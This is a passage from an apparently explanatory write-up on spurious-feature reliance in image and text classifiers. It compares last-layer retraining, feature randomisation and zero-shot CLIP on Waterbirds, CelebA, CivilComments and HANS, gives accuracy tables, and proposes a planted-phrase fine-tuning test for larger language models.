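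Alavi tested this with a pretrained ResNet-50 on newly made Waterbirds pictures that had those two match rates. The table shows accuracy after training with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

| Randomised in training | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
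| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Randomising one feature always raised worst-group accuracy but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the other feature was wrong. The original Waterbirds has groups for only one spurious feature, so it cannot show this side effect.

Last-layer retraining worked poorly in another of Alavi's experiments, where a ResNet-18 without pretraining learned to tell cats from dogs. The small pictures had four planted features: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each matched the label 95% of the time. ERM reached 99.2% accuracy on pictures like the training ones, but 0.0% when all four features pointed to the wrong class. Retraining only the last layer on edited pictures raised the second figure to 19.0%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. On the pictures with watermarks, where the network was pretrained, last-layer retraining alone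 reached 95.7%. The last-layer view thus fits networks that begin with good core features, while the signal-strength view better fits this network, which never learned to recognize the animals well.

### Image-text models and language models

Alavi repeated the watermark experiment with a base-size CLIP model, once with full fine-tuning and once with a linear probe. On average, accuracy always changed in the direction the additive rule predicts. An image-text model can therefore show the same trade-off between two planted features as a ResNet.

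CLIP's zero-shot results suggest that training on skewed data causes much of the failure on other datasets. On CelebA, UrbanCars and both versions of Spawrious, CLIP without fine-tuning beat the fine-tuned ERM network by 23 to 50 points. On Waterbirds it was three points worse. But CLIP also had much broader pretraining than the ERM network, so a comparison with CLIP fine-tuned on each dataset would be more convincing. The wording of the class descriptions also matters. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports 51.3% for zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds, whereas Alavi chose the wording by validation accuracy and got 71.0%.

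Hill and colleagues' main finding also holds on at least one language dataset. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as religions are the spurious feature. The correlation between accuracy after last-layer retraining and ERM accuracy at the same group balance was again above 0.9.

Alavi also trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a 2019 set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. A model that uses shared words to predict that one sentence follows from the other gets about half of HANS wrong. ERM scored 59.0%, not far above chance. Adding training sentences rewritten in 12 ways raised this to 64.7%, a much smaller gain than exact edits gave on pictures. This shortcut arose naturally from the data, so the experiment does not control how strongly shared words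 predicted the label.

This evidence is too thin to extend the Waterbirds findings to large language models. BERT-base is very small by current standards, and both experiments test classification, not text generation. A closer test would plant a harmless phrase in 95% of the fine-tuning examples with one answer and 5% of those with the other, then reverse those proportions at test time. Researchers could fine-tune models of several sizes from one family on the same examples and fit a linear probe to each fine-tuned model on balanced data. If reliance on the phrase falls as model size increases while the probes stay equally accurate, larger models are using similar features better. If the probes also fail, fine-tuning has lost information that a new last layer cannot recover.
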